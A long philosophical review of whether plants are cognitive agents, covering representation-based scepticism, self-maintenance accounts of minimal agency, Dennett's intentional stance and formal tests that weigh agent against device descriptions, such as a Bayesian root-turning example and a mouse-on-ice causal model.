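The second part of the garage door comparison is that neither the door nor the plant has states that mean anything to it. A label attached by somebody else doesn't count as meaning in this sense. When a thermostat's display reads 19, the digits are about temperature only because people use them that way. If everyone agreed to read them as the day of the month, nothing in the device would make that wrong. Philosophers call this derived content because it comes from the device's makers and users. A person's belief that the room is cold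 has non-derived content because it is about the room whether or not anyone interprets it.

The sensor behind the display does carry information without anyone interpreting it, as smoke carries information about fire, but information of this kind cannot be mistaken. If sunlight warms the thermostat so that it reads 25°C in a cold room, the sensor is still responding correctly to its own temperature. The reading is wrong only because people wanted to know the temperature of the room.

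Lee reconstructs the sceptical argument from the work of Adams, Ken Aizawa and others. In outline:

1. Cognition is computation over representations with non-derived content, where computation means handling internal states according to rules.
2. Nobody has shown that plants have such representations.
3. So nobody has shown that plants are cognitive.

Sceptics often draw the stronger conclusion that plants are *not* cognitive, but this needs a stronger second premise, that plants lack these representations.

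One reason to accept the first premise is that cognitive science has had success with explanations based on inner representations, notably after Noam Chomsky's attack on the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had tried to explain language without them. Another is that the premise keeps cognition separate from the behaviour it causes. If clever behaviour were itself cognition, cognition could not explain it. Aizawa accepts that growing towards light is adaptive, for example, but thinks a plant might do it without any representation, in which case the behaviour isn't cognitive.

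For Adams, a state needs more than non-derived content to count as cognitive. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims explains this requirement with one of Adams's examples. Someone who feels a room getting warmer is also sensing an increase in the average kinetic energy of the air molecules, because these are the same change. But the person can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. Thoughts therefore distinguish things that sensory information does not, and Adams counts only states at this conceptual level, which can be true or false, as cognitive.

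A plant might meet the weaker requirement. Many plants respond to the far-red light typical of crowded conditions by growing longer stems. Gianoli describes an experiment by Carlos Ballaré and colleagues in which plants surrounded by neighbours did not lengthen their stems when filters removed the far-red light. One could say that these plants wrongly registered open space, or that, like the thermostat in the sun, they responded correctly to the light that reached them. The difference from the thermostat is that a plant that gets this wrong may end up in the shade, so the contrast Bechtel and Bich draw between organisms and thermostats seems to apply to error as well.

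Lee nevertheless grants the second premise for the sake of argument. Plant scientists rarely explain behaviour by computation over representations. When they do say that a plant computes, they often confuse a computer model of the plant with computation in the plant, or use a very weak notion of computing. Most defenders of plant cognition don't rely on such representations, and Lee knows of no comprehensive defence of plant computation. Segundo Ortin points out that Adams and Aizawa give no substantial argument that plants lack representations altogether, and cites a 2024 proposal by Davis and others that plant behaviour results from computation spread through the whole organism. For now, it is safer to say that no one has shown that plants compute over representations than to say that they don't.

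Enactivists reject the first premise. Like Maturana, they describe cognition as an organism's interaction with its surroundings, and they deny that it fundamentally involves representation, even in humans. Lee reports that the philosopher Chauncey Maher thinks the best case against plant minds depends on representation, and thinks plants have minds if enactivism is right. But some enactivists, including Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo, remain sceptical about plants, so dropping the requirement for representation doesn't settle the question by itself.

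Segundo Ortin objects more generally to making representation part of the definition of cognition. Suppose researchers found that people remember past events without using representations. Someone who accepted that definition would have to reject the finding, call it incomplete, or deny that this kind of memory was cognitive. No evidence could then count against the theory that cognition is representational.

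This is a good objection to a stipulated definition, but sceptics do better to treat the representation requirement as a discovery about human and animal minds, which they can then apply to plants. Chemists similarly discovered that water is H₂O by studying clear cases, and could then say that some other colourless liquid wasn't water. On this reading, evidence could refute the requirement, but it would have to be evidence about people and animals rather than plants.

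Even if the argument succeeds, it bears on agency only if we also assume that nothing can act without cognition. One reason to accept this assumption is that we explain why Anna reached for the water by what she wanted and what she believed was in the glass, and without states like these it is hard to say how her drinking differs from a swallowing reflex. But defenders of minimal agency dispute this assumption, and none of the arguments about plant representations supports it.

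### One verdict or several

Lee thinks the debate over representation is heading for a stalemate. Lee proposes that researchers ask which capacities associated with cognition plants have, how each one works, and how closely it resembles the same capacity in animals, rather than seek a single verdict on whether plants are cognitive. Lee compares this verdict to declaring that a virus is or isn't alive, from which a biologist learns little about how the virus resembles a cell and how it differs.

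The proposal works whether or not cognition has a single defining feature. Even if the sceptics are right that plants are not cognitive, that would not settle whether pea plants can learn by association, a question that a failed replication has left open. Lee thinks the main value of viewing plants as cognitive may be that it prompts researchers to run such experiments.

One objection to describing plants by a profile of capacities is that it changes the subject, since sceptics wanted to know whether plants are *really* cognitive. Lee answers that such a profile is one legitimate way of saying what is cognitive about them. A second objection is that psychologists disagree about how to identify capacities even in animals. Lee expects less trouble identifying simple forms of learning than deciding, say, whether chimpanzees understand other minds. Where a capacity is disputed, Lee suggests comparing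 species on several narrower dimensions.

Listing a plant's capacities seems clearly better for experiments than arguing about the word. It helps less with agency, because the list does not show which capacities matter to acting. If a plant had a good memory but no ability to choose, we would still need a criterion to decide whether it acts.

### The case against animal metaphors

Gianoli objects to a method of reasoning, and states in a footnote that the essay does not deny plant agency. The worry is that words such as "brain" and "vision" lead researchers to start with a conclusion and fit the facts to it. For example, Trewavas listed four features of brains: control of behaviour, integration of the senses, memory and decision-making. He then matched each to something roots do and concluded that Darwin's comparison was correct. This does not answer the interesting question of how an organism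 without a brain does these things.

The climbing vine *Boquila trifoliolata* shows how this can affect an experiment. It grows in the rainforests of southern South America and can imitate the size, shape, colour and even spiny tips of the leaves of more than 20 other species, sometimes without touching them. Gianoli, who first reported the mimicry with a colleague in 2014, thinks airborne microbes may carry genetic material between the plants. Others have suggested that the vine sees its neighbours with tiny eyes.

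To test this, White and Yamashita (2022) grew *Boquila* near plastic vines and found differences in leaf shape and size, which they took as mimicry. Segundo Ortin calls the vision hypothesis contentious but cites the result as preliminary support. Gianoli points out that the two groups of plants also differed in their distance from the plastic, their stage of development and the light they received. Development and light are known to change leaf shape, so the experiment cannot show that the plastic had an effect. Vision alone would also not explain how the vine produces a matching leaf. Gianoli also objects to counting every response to light as vision, because a suntan would then be "skin vision".

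Trewavas defends metaphors on the grounds that they stimulate the imagination and lead to experiments. The vision metaphor led to an experiment specific enough for a critic to find its faults. Gianoli accepts that metaphors can be useful, but asks researchers to check whether they can describe the phenomenon without the metaphor, whether it narrows the questions they ask, and whether it captures what is essential. These questions also apply to the metaphors sceptics use. "Programme" comes from computing and "garage door" from engineering, and someone who starts with either may likewise be inclined to find only triggers and fixed responses.

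### Worms, spiders and people

Calvo and Segundo-Ortin's reply to their critics, *Plant sentience revisited*, warns of double standards. One way to check for these is to apply the sceptics' requirements to animals and to people acting without much thought.

Adams's requirement of concepts is the most demanding. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo warn that it could restrict cognition to humans, and Segundo-Ortin doubts that even young children would all meet it. Sims gives the example of a baseball player who catches a high ball by running so that it stays steady in the field of view. The player doesn't need to calculate where the ball will land or have a concept of its path. Adams could fairly reply that the player still wants to catch a ball and knows what one is. But Adams couldn't say the same of a spider or a worm, so anyone who thinks these animals act has a reason to reject the requirement as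 a criterion for agency.

Sims proposes a weaker requirement for agency. Some wild yeasts begin preparing to digest galactose, a second-choice sugar, when their supply of glucose falls but before it runs out. They use energy now to avoid starving later. Sims counts this as a weak form of representation, directed at both a future state and a response to it, and thinks it leaves room for "a kind of primitive agency". Simple animals and probably many plants would meet this requirement. But it is hard to show that the yeast anticipates anything, because it may only have inherited a rule that links falling glucose to the production of certain enzymes.

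Mallatt and colleagues use a different test, intended for consciousness. An organism behaves proactively if it finds a goal with no sensory trail to follow. In one experiment, jumping spiders on top of a cylinder could see prey on one of two perches. To reach it, they had to climb down, lose sight of it and choose between two roundabout routes along bent poles. Clear plastic around the prey sealed in its smell. The spiders usually took the correct route two to four times as often as the wrong one. According to Mallatt and colleagues, no experiment has shown a plant doing anything similar, because plants have always had a stimulus to follow. The mallow that turns before sunrise is a possible counterexample, since it has no light to follow at night, but an internal clock would explain the turning without a mental map.

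This test would exclude too much as a criterion for agency. Mallatt and colleagues themselves compare the searching growth of plants to the foraging of *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm that they consider unconscious. The worm follows tastes and smells to patches of bacteria, and searches systematically when it loses the trail. It would fail the spider's test, but it is odd to say that it does nothing when it crawls towards food. A person who follows the smell of baking to the kitchen is certainly acting, even though they aren't using a mental map to find the source either.

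The idea that communication requires an intention to influence the receiver has a similar problem. A female moth that attracts males with her scent may not intend to influence them, so the requirement might rule out her signal as well as those of plants. Segundo Ortin attributes the idea to Correia-Caeiro and Liebal, who argue that plants under stress release chemicals that neighbours merely happen to pick up.

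Standards for agency can also be too loose. Mallatt and colleagues describe an experiment on rats whose spinal cords had been disconnected from their brains. Whenever a hind leg drooped far enough, an electrode on the foot touched salt water, completing a circuit that delivered a shock. The leg stayed up for longer as the shocks were repeated. The isolated cord had learned from the consequences of a movement, which no one has shown a plant to do. Yet few people would call a spinal cord an agent, and one plausible reason is that it is only part of an animal and has no life of its own to maintain.

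## The view that agency begins with self-maintaining organisms

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue that agency begins with systems that maintain themselves. Their standard example is a bacterium. By contrast, a rat's isolated spinal cord can learn to hold up a leg, but it relies on the rest of the rat for food and repair.

Barandiaran and colleagues compare definitions of "agent" from robotics, computing and biology, and find that most rely on words like "action" and "goal" without explaining them. The definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in a particular environment. They turn this idea into the three conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, and count a system as an agent if and only if it meets all three.

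### The three conditions

Individuality means that a system's own activity marks it off from its surroundings. A bacterium meets this condition because its chemistry produces the membrane that holds the chemistry together. A gas in a tank does not, because only the tank keeps it in one place. A "workplace" consisting of a desk, a lamp and a pen also fails the condition, because people group these objects together and nothing in the objects themselves binds them into a unit.

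Barandiaran and colleagues support this condition with a regress argument. If a system were an individual only because an observer had picked it out, that observer would need another observer to pick it out, and so on without end. They take from the philosopher Hans Jonas the idea that people give an artefact its identity, whereas an organism has its own. The regress shows that some things must be individuals in their own right, but not that every agent must be one. Someone who thinks a robot can act with an identity given to it by people could therefore accept the argument.

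Interactional asymmetry means that the system is itself a source of its exchange with the environment. It is tempting to define this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird supplies very little and still acts. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry as *modulation*, a change that the system makes to the conditions of the exchange. If S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions that shape how they affect each other, then:

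- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), for a limited time, where p is one or more of the conditions in Q

In the first two equations, the system and its environment affect each other symmetrically. The third adds an asymmetry because the system's state changes some of the conditions. The diver's legs replace solid ground with free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. A bacterium that changes how often it tumbles also meets this requirement. A kitten warmed by its mother does not, because the mother controls the exchange, and neither does a cell that merely takes in water by osmosis. But Barandiaran and colleagues admit that whether something counts as a condition or an ordinary variable is often the modeller's choice, so the equations can't resolve every hard case.

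Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own, not just in an observer's judgment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets this condition because it can fail to get what it needs. A planet doesn't meet it because it cannot fail to obey gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremor, but the tremor is not an action because it isn't governed by any of the person's goals or norms.

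### How self-maintenance produces a standard

A living cell is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible. Any of them would tend to run down if cut off from the network. The cell therefore has to keep doing certain things to survive, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad, regardless of what anyone thinks. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a network of this kind that also adjusts its exchange with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes.

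This idea comes from autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept that Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* gives Varela's definition: an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which in turn regenerate the network and make it a distinguishable unit. This definition alone covers individuality but not action. A cell taking in water by osmosis, for example, is still producing itself but isn't controlling the flow. Later theorists, including Di Paolo, therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to change its relation to its environment in ways that help it persist.

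A candle flame is a useful test. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. Each of these processes would stop without the others, so the flame seems to have individuality, and perhaps even a standard, since a draught is bad for it. But it does little or nothing to adjust its exchange with the air, so it isn't an agent. This is the right result, but the example suggests that the account's requirement for normativity is rather easy to meet. A critic can say that "the flame will go out unless it gets wax" describes a dependence and not a standard. The account needs only a difference between success and failure that doesn't depend on an observer, which is a modest sense of "standard" but perhaps enough for minimal agency.

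Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive and having to regulate one's exchanges with the environment is sufficient for agency, but that other self-sustaining networks, including networks of habits, might also qualify. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a philosopher struggling to write a paper well. The standard for writing well comes from the habits and interests that make someone a philosopher, and those habits survive only if the person keeps acting on them.

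### Related accounts disagree about plants

None of the worked cases in *Defining Agency* is a plant. In *Enacting Plant-Inspired Robotics*, Lee and Calvo (2022) apply the account to plants and conclude that all higher plants are genuine agents, while most robots are not. For example, they compare plants with robots that "grow" like roots by turning a thin tube inside out at the tip. The tube comes off a spool in a base station and is driven by pressure from outside, whereas a plant has to find and process the material it grows from. Di Paolo's scepticism about plant cognition, mentioned above, is consistent with the 2009 account, which doesn't make cognition a condition of agency.

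In Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's similar theory of biological autonomy, an agent's organisation makes its behaviour possible, and the behaviour helps to maintain that organisation. Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo's earlier definition of basic autonomy requires a system to manage the flow of matter and energy through itself so that it can control both its own construction and its exchanges with the environment. Plants appear to exercise both kinds of control.

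However, some theorists of autonomy add that an organism with many cells acts as a whole only if a regulatory centre ties together the processes that build its body and those that deal with its surroundings. Plants may not meet this requirement, since their regulation is spread throughout the body. Barandiaran and colleagues hold almost the opposite view. They think regulation must come from the organisation as a whole, because a central controller with a fixed norm would act on the rest of the system like an outside constraint. On their view, a plant's lack of a centre is close to a requirement for agency.

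Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, also sets a low threshold for agency but excludes plants. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, explains that for Burge an action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities". A paramecium, a single-celled animal-like organism, acts when it swims or eats. Shivering and coughing are behaviour but usually not action. Plants don't behave at all in Burge's sense, so they can't act.

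Pollon objects that nobody can say what the central capacities are. In a paramecium, the nucleus helps to regulate almost everything, so almost everything would be an action. If only direct control counts, the nucleus controls cell division but not swimming, which depends mainly on the cell's membrane and its electrical gates. An animal's nervous system also controls shivering and coughing. One could narrow "central" to the parts of the brain that perceive and plan, but this would bring back the mental representations that Burge wanted to leave out of his account of primitive agency. This objection seems strong, and it also weakens the case against plants, because if it is unclear what makes a paramecium's capacities central, it is hard to say that an oak lacks it.

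Linson and Calvo (2020) criticise a related habit, which they trace to Aristotle, of treating the ability to move from place to place as a mark of agency. Pollon's own proposal is open to this criticism to some extent, because it counts an organism as acting when it moves towards the best overall place for its various needs. That description suits a swimming alga better than a rooted tree.

Denis Walsh, Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek defend the broader view that organisms are agents and that biologists should take this into account when explaining development and evolution. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Walsh defines an agent as a goal-directed system whose repertoire of responses lets it experience its conditions as opportunities or obstacles. A plant that grows a longer stem when neighbours crowd it fits this definition quite well. The definition covers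 what a system can do in pursuit of a goal and doesn't mention whether it produces or repairs itself. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* treats the constitutive and dynamical approaches to agency as competing strategies, so they shouldn't be merged just because both count plants as agents.

DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, argue that current biology does not support the claim that agency is something physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain. This is a serious objection to using agency as an extra cause in evolution. It is a weaker objection to the 2009 account, which is an attempt to specify the kind of mechanism that makes something an agent and does not depend on agency being inexplicable.

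### Is a plant one individual?

A strawberry plant sends out runners that take root and become new plants with the same genes. An orchard apple tree is usually a graft, with branches of one variety growing on the roots of another. A willow twig pushed into damp soil can grow into a tree. A plant's leaves with their buds, and its branching roots, are repeated units that it can lose and replace, whereas a dog cannot replace its one heart.

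How many individuals there are depends on the criterion. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) lists four classical candidates: genetic continuity, immune self-recognition, autonomous reproduction, and metabolic closure, which is roughly the self-producing chemistry described above. If the criterion is genetic continuity, a field of cloned strawberries could be one individual and a grafted apple tree two. Under a criterion of mutual dependence, the apple tree is one individual because its roots need sugar from the leaves and its leaves need water from the roots. A young strawberry plant starts as part of its parent and becomes a separate individual once it can live without the runner. There may be no exact moment when this happens, but birth and cell division don't happen at an exact moment either.

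The willow twig is less of a problem than it looks, because while it is on the tree, it takes part in the tree's network. Until it separates, its ability to maintain itself alone makes it only a possible individual. Semi-independent modules make a plant more loosely unified than a dog, but the account can allow for this as long as the modules depend on each other.

Underground fungi are a harder case for the 2009 definition. Many plants get nutrients from fungi around their roots and supply the fungi with carbon in return. Rosciglione argues that plants cannot be understood as isolated individuals, although some claims about trees supporting each other through fungal networks are too speculative. Under the 2009 definition, a process in the environment stays outside the system if it doesn't depend on the system in return. But the fungi do depend on the plant, so the definition, taken literally,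 might make an oak and its fungi a single agent. A defender could say that an individual consists of the parts that depend on each other most, and that the oak's roots and leaves need each other more than either needs a particular fungus. This is plausible, but it turns a yes-or-no condition into a matter of degree.

A plant's boundary keeps changing as it grows, but the plant still has one. Plants have membranes, bark and waxy leaf surfaces, and they control what crosses some of them. *The Umwelten of Plants, an Agentive Perspective* (Pouteau, 2025) discusses a more radical view, that plants are "open beings" with neither an inside nor an outside. If this were literally true, plants would have no boundary across which to regulate anything, and they would fail the individuality condition.

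### Does growth regulate the exchange?

The easiest evidence of asymmetry in plants comes from the tiny pores in their leaves rather than from growth. These pores let in carbon dioxide and let out water vapour. When water runs short, the cells around them change shape and close them, so the plant loses less water but also takes in less carbon dioxide. The plant is changing the conditions of its exchange with the air, which is what the third equation describes.

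Growth can do the same more slowly. When a seedling bends towards a window, its new position affects how much light its leaves catch for days or weeks. A puddle in the sun warms and evaporates, but nothing in it adjusts its exposure. Lee and Calvo point out that growth in animals is mostly maturation, whereas plants keep growing in response to their surroundings throughout their lives. So there is no good reason to exclude growth as such. Growth counts when it changes the plant's exchange with its surroundings and varies with conditions in ways that help maintain the plant. A stem that simply gets thicker each year is a weaker case.

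But if the seedling's bending is an action by this standard, the growth of protective helmets in Birch's water fleas probably is too. Supporters can accept this, since Barandiaran and colleagues offer their definition as one of minimal agency and don't expect it to fit every use of the word. Still, the definition makes "action" much broader than it is in ordinary speech.

They could narrow it by requiring that an agent act as a whole and not be driven by one of its parts. But they leave open how to treat reflexes, in which a mechanism works independently of the rest of the organism yet still does something useful. A seedling bending may be such a case, since much of the process takes place within a short stretch of stem. A plant that grows more root and less shoot in dry soil is a better candidate for agency, because distant parts have to adjust to each other.

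### Whose standard is it?

The account depends on the claim that an organism's standards are its own, while an artefact's are its maker's. Maher, in *Perceiving Plants*, compares a plant with a water wheel. People gave the wheel its goal of powering a mill, and the miller has to fix it when it goes wrong. If a plant's shoots or roots go off course, the plant itself corrects them. *Pregnant Agencies* uses the word "heteronomous" for a system whose norms come from outside.

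But a plant didn't choose its standards either. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose shoots grew towards light, and the seedling inherited the result. On the selected-effects view of function, which Desmond and Huneman discuss in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, a trait is *for* whatever effect caused selection to preserve it. Phototropism would then have a purpose, but one that came from a history before the seedling existed. A spam filter also has a history that favoured some results over others, because engineers trained it by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors. If history is enough to give the seedling a standard of its own, it is unclear why the filter's history wouldn't do the same.

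A defender might answer that a machine's goals can come from its designer, whereas natural selection has no goals to pass on to a seedling, so the seedling's goals must be its own. This doesn't follow, because the goals might belong to nobody. A commenter on Maher's post makes roughly this objection, saying that ducks don't have webbed feet *in order to* swim. The answer also implies that a wheat plant's goals belong to the farmers who bred wheat for their own purposes, but the plant's need for water doesn't belong to them.

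A better reply is that in both cases ownership depends on how the system works now, not on its origin. If a seedling in the wild fails to reach light, it runs out of sugar, and the processes that bend its stem break down with the rest. When the stem does reach light, the bending has helped to sustain the processes that produced it. A spam filter that lets through a fraudulent email keeps running as before, and only its users are worse off. By the same reasoning, a bacterium that chemists designed and built from scratch would have its own standards from the moment it had to feed itself. *Defining Agency* supports this reply, because it requires an agent to "benefit" or "suffer" from its actions in ways that affect its continued activity.

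One objection is that a spam filter's survival also depends on how well it works, because people delete bad ones. But that standard is applied from outside and isn't the filter's own, just as a milk quota isn't a cow's own standard even if the farmer slaughters cows that give too little milk. The cow also has hunger, which is part of how it keeps itself alive, and a filter has nothing comparable. This could change if a program had to secure the resources it runs on. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* explores something similar for software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, but treats its economic condition only as a precondition for the program to have norms of its own.

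Some AI researchers drop the requirement that a system's goals be its own. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) bases a classification partly on the three conditions from 2009, but its normativity condition requires only that goals guide a system's behaviour, even if people set those goals. This is easier to check and may be more useful to a company choosing software, but it removes the feature that was supposed to distinguish a bacterium from a water wheel.

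The better reply has difficulty accounting for reproduction, however. Thale cress flowers, sets seed and dies, so flowering uses up the plant's resources without helping it survive. Natural selection easily explains why flowering counts as a success, but self-maintenance doesn't. A defender could say that the whole line of descent maintains itself, but then the agent would no longer be the individual plant. Alternatively, a defender could accept that only some of the standards that apply to a plant are its own, so that growing towards light could be its own goal while producing seeds might not be.

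## The view that an agent is whatever is best explained as one

The self-maintenance account does not easily explain why flowering is a success for thale cress. Someone who only wants to predict the plant can count flowering as a success, because the plant behaves as if it were trying to leave seeds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of beliefs and goals on how useful such descriptions are for predicting behavior. Applied to agency, his account implies that an agent is any system best explained by treating it as one, whatever it is made of and wherever its goals came from.

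### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. The design stance uses what the system is for, so someone can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing how it works. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. According to Dennett, people are right to take the intentional stance when it predicts the system better than simpler descriptions do.

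Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it gets too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network picks strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its play well.

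A seedling under a single lamp is similar to the thermostat. The mechanical description, "lengthen the darker side of the stem", and the intentional one, "get the tip into the light", are about equally short and predict much the same bending. The intentional description should be more useful where a plant reaches the same result by several routes, because a list of responses needs a rule for each route, while one goal may cover them all.

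Critics think that reasons have to be inside the system. Colaço (2022), in *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive*, reports an argument by Adams and Garrison that the chemicals which turn a leaf towards the light don't represent any goal of the plant's, so the plant isn't doing anything for reasons of its own. Dennett requires only that the reasons make sense of the behaviour. The disagreement is partly about how much the intentional stance is supposed to establish, since one can accept that it is useful to treat a plant as an agent and still think that real agency requires more. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, deliberately leave this open. They think it is worth knowing in what sense a thermostat behaves *as if* it were an agent, even if the sceptics are right that it isn't one.

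### Levin's continuum

The biologist Michael Levin denies that there is a sharp line between agents and everything else. *Temporal depth in a coherent self and in depersonalization* lists three principles behind his framework: minds differ by degrees, they require no particular material, and experiments should take precedence over philosophical debate without data. *Mind Everywhere* defines an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and intelligence as the ability to achieve a goal by different means. The lowest forms of intelligence require only persistence and plasticity in promoting a goal.

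On this account, a collection of parts is an agent to the extent that the parts work together towards goals on a different scale from their own. This may answer Firn's worry about whether a plant is an individual. An oak would be one agent to the extent that its roots and branches together achieve something that none of them pursues separately, and a loosely connected clump of strawberry plants would be one agent to a lesser extent.

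*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes cognition as the computations between perception and action that let a system take account of more than the present moment. The length of time a system takes account of is, alone, a poor measure of agency. It would rank *E. coli*, whose chemical record covers a few seconds, below a flytrap, which retains a touch for about half a minute, and both below a plant primed by a past attack. But it would also rank a heating timer, which covers a whole day, above the flytrap.

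The framework can become very broad. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, note that Levin has even counted memories as agents, since a traumatic memory can persist despite a person's efforts to suppress it. They prefer a more demanding concept, in which an agent builds a model of the world, uses it to compare the likely results of different actions, and can reliably carry out the best one. Someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus does this, but nobody has shown that a seedling does. They accept that different fields may need different concepts. Theirs would be a poor definition of *minimal* agency because it leaves out most of what simple animals do.

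A continuum must also allow a score of zero, or it has the same defect as Trewavas's definition of intelligence. Colaço quotes some supporters of research on basal cognition who say that whether to call bacteria cognitive is a matter of personal choice, and that what matters is whether researchers make progress by treating them that way. Colaço interprets such broad concepts as conjectures, which researchers adopt to find out whether plants and animals really have something in common, and may later reject. This interpretation makes the continuum respectable as a research programme, but still leaves open what result would lead anyone to reject it.

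The parity test described earlier is more specific. *Beyond the Mark of the Cognitive*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, calls it the Explanatory Parity Heuristic. Dennett compares two descriptions of one system, while this test compares the best explanations of two systems, such as a plant and an animal. The comparison fails if we have an independent reason to treat the two systems differently. *Beyond the Mark of the Cognitive* suggests trying the heuristic on an experiment about risk-taking in pea roots. The test would be easier to apply if there were an agreed way to measure how much better one explanation is than another.

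### Weighing an agent against a device

Orseau and colleagues compare the stances mathematically. They consider a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step, as a root tip might sense moisture and then turn left or right. A *device* model predicts each output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* model assumes a goal for the system, calculates which outputs would best serve that goal in the given surroundings, and predicts that the system will usually produce one of them.

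Let H be the record of outputs that the system produced in response to its inputs. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | H) = P(H | agent) × P(agent) / [P(H | agent) × P(agent) + P(H | device) × P(device)]

P(H | agent) is the probability of the record if the system is an agent. It is an average over all the agent models under consideration, in which more plausible models have more weight. P(H | device) is the same kind of average over device models. Orseau and colleagues start by giving "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each, so the formula becomes:

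P(agent | H) = P(H | agent) / [P(H | agent) + P(H | device)]

Suppose, as an invented example, that a root makes ten turns in a box of soil. Under the agent model, the root is seeking the wettest patch in the box, and each turn it made has a probability of 0.9. Under the best device model, the root turns towards whichever side of its tip is wetter now, and each turn it made has a probability of only 0.6, because the way to the wettest patch sometimes leads through drier soil. To simplify the calculation, suppose there are no other models.

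- Probability of the ten turns under the agent model: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349
- Probability of the ten turns under the device model: 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.00605
- Ratio: 0.349 / 0.00605 ≈ 58

From even priors, the odds are therefore about 58 to 1 that the root is an agent, a probability of about 98%. Someone who started at 1% would end up at about 37%. Ten more turns like these would persuade that person too, since the ratio for twenty turns is over 3,300 to 1. But more turns don't help if the comparison leaves out the right device model. If a botanist found a rule that also took account of gravity and gave each turn a probability of 0.85, the odds from the first ten turns would fall to about 1.8 to 1.

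Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, a fixed rule determined each move from the previous move and whatever was in the square ahead, which allows over 100 trillion rules. In the agent models, the triangle had one of only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and made occasional mistakes.

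| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct one, partly because it was longer and so contained more moves that a device model could predict incorrectly. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. The device description of this trial was much better than agent models with a single permanent goal, but much worse than agent models whose goals could change. Plants' needs also change, so a root that grows first towards water and later towards nitrate might look like a poor agent to an observer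 who had allowed for only one goal.

The weights of the models also matter. One option is to halve a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, so that a device rule tailored to each of the ten turns would count for very little. However, a long enough device program could contain its own general method for pursuing goals. Describing any agent as a device would then take only a fixed number of extra bits, however much evidence there was. Penalising programs for their running time reduces this problem, but the penalty does not cover the agent models' planning, so almost everything might look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

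An observer also has to choose what kind of agent to model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which holds that agency comes in degrees, says an agent may either update its beliefs exactly by Bayes's rule and maximise expected utility, or be an "active predictor" that updates its beliefs only approximately. An observer who models the wrong kind could underrate the agency of a system that pursues its goals in the other way.

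### Every behaviour fits some goal

McGregor and colleagues prove that for any deterministic behaviour, there is some imagined environment and goal for which that behaviour is the uniquely best strategy. For example, suppose a system believes it will permanently lose all chance of success as soon as it does anything other than what it actually does. A clock moves its hands exactly as a rational agent with that belief would. So if an agent were just anything that behaves optimally for *some* set of goals and beliefs, every deterministic system would be an agent.

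McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for approaches like the agents-and-devices calculation. The calculation can avoid the trivial result by leaving out such contrived goals or giving them very little weight, but its outcome then depends heavily on which goals are listed. In the grid, the experimenters chose four balloons as the goals. For plants, biologists have independent reasons to include water, light, nutrients and seeds, so the list is not arbitrary. It would be less clear what to include for an unfamiliar organism.

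### The changed-effects test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection to the calculation. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour is optimal for stopping water, and a method that looks only at what a system does could mistake it for an agent. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

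Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The causal graph is:

choice → position → cheese

These arrows show what affects what on a single occasion. Kenton and colleagues then add a second layer, with a node for the rule that governs each part of the first. The second layer contains the mouse's way of choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. An experimenter can intervene on one of these rules and see whether the mouse's way of choosing changes.

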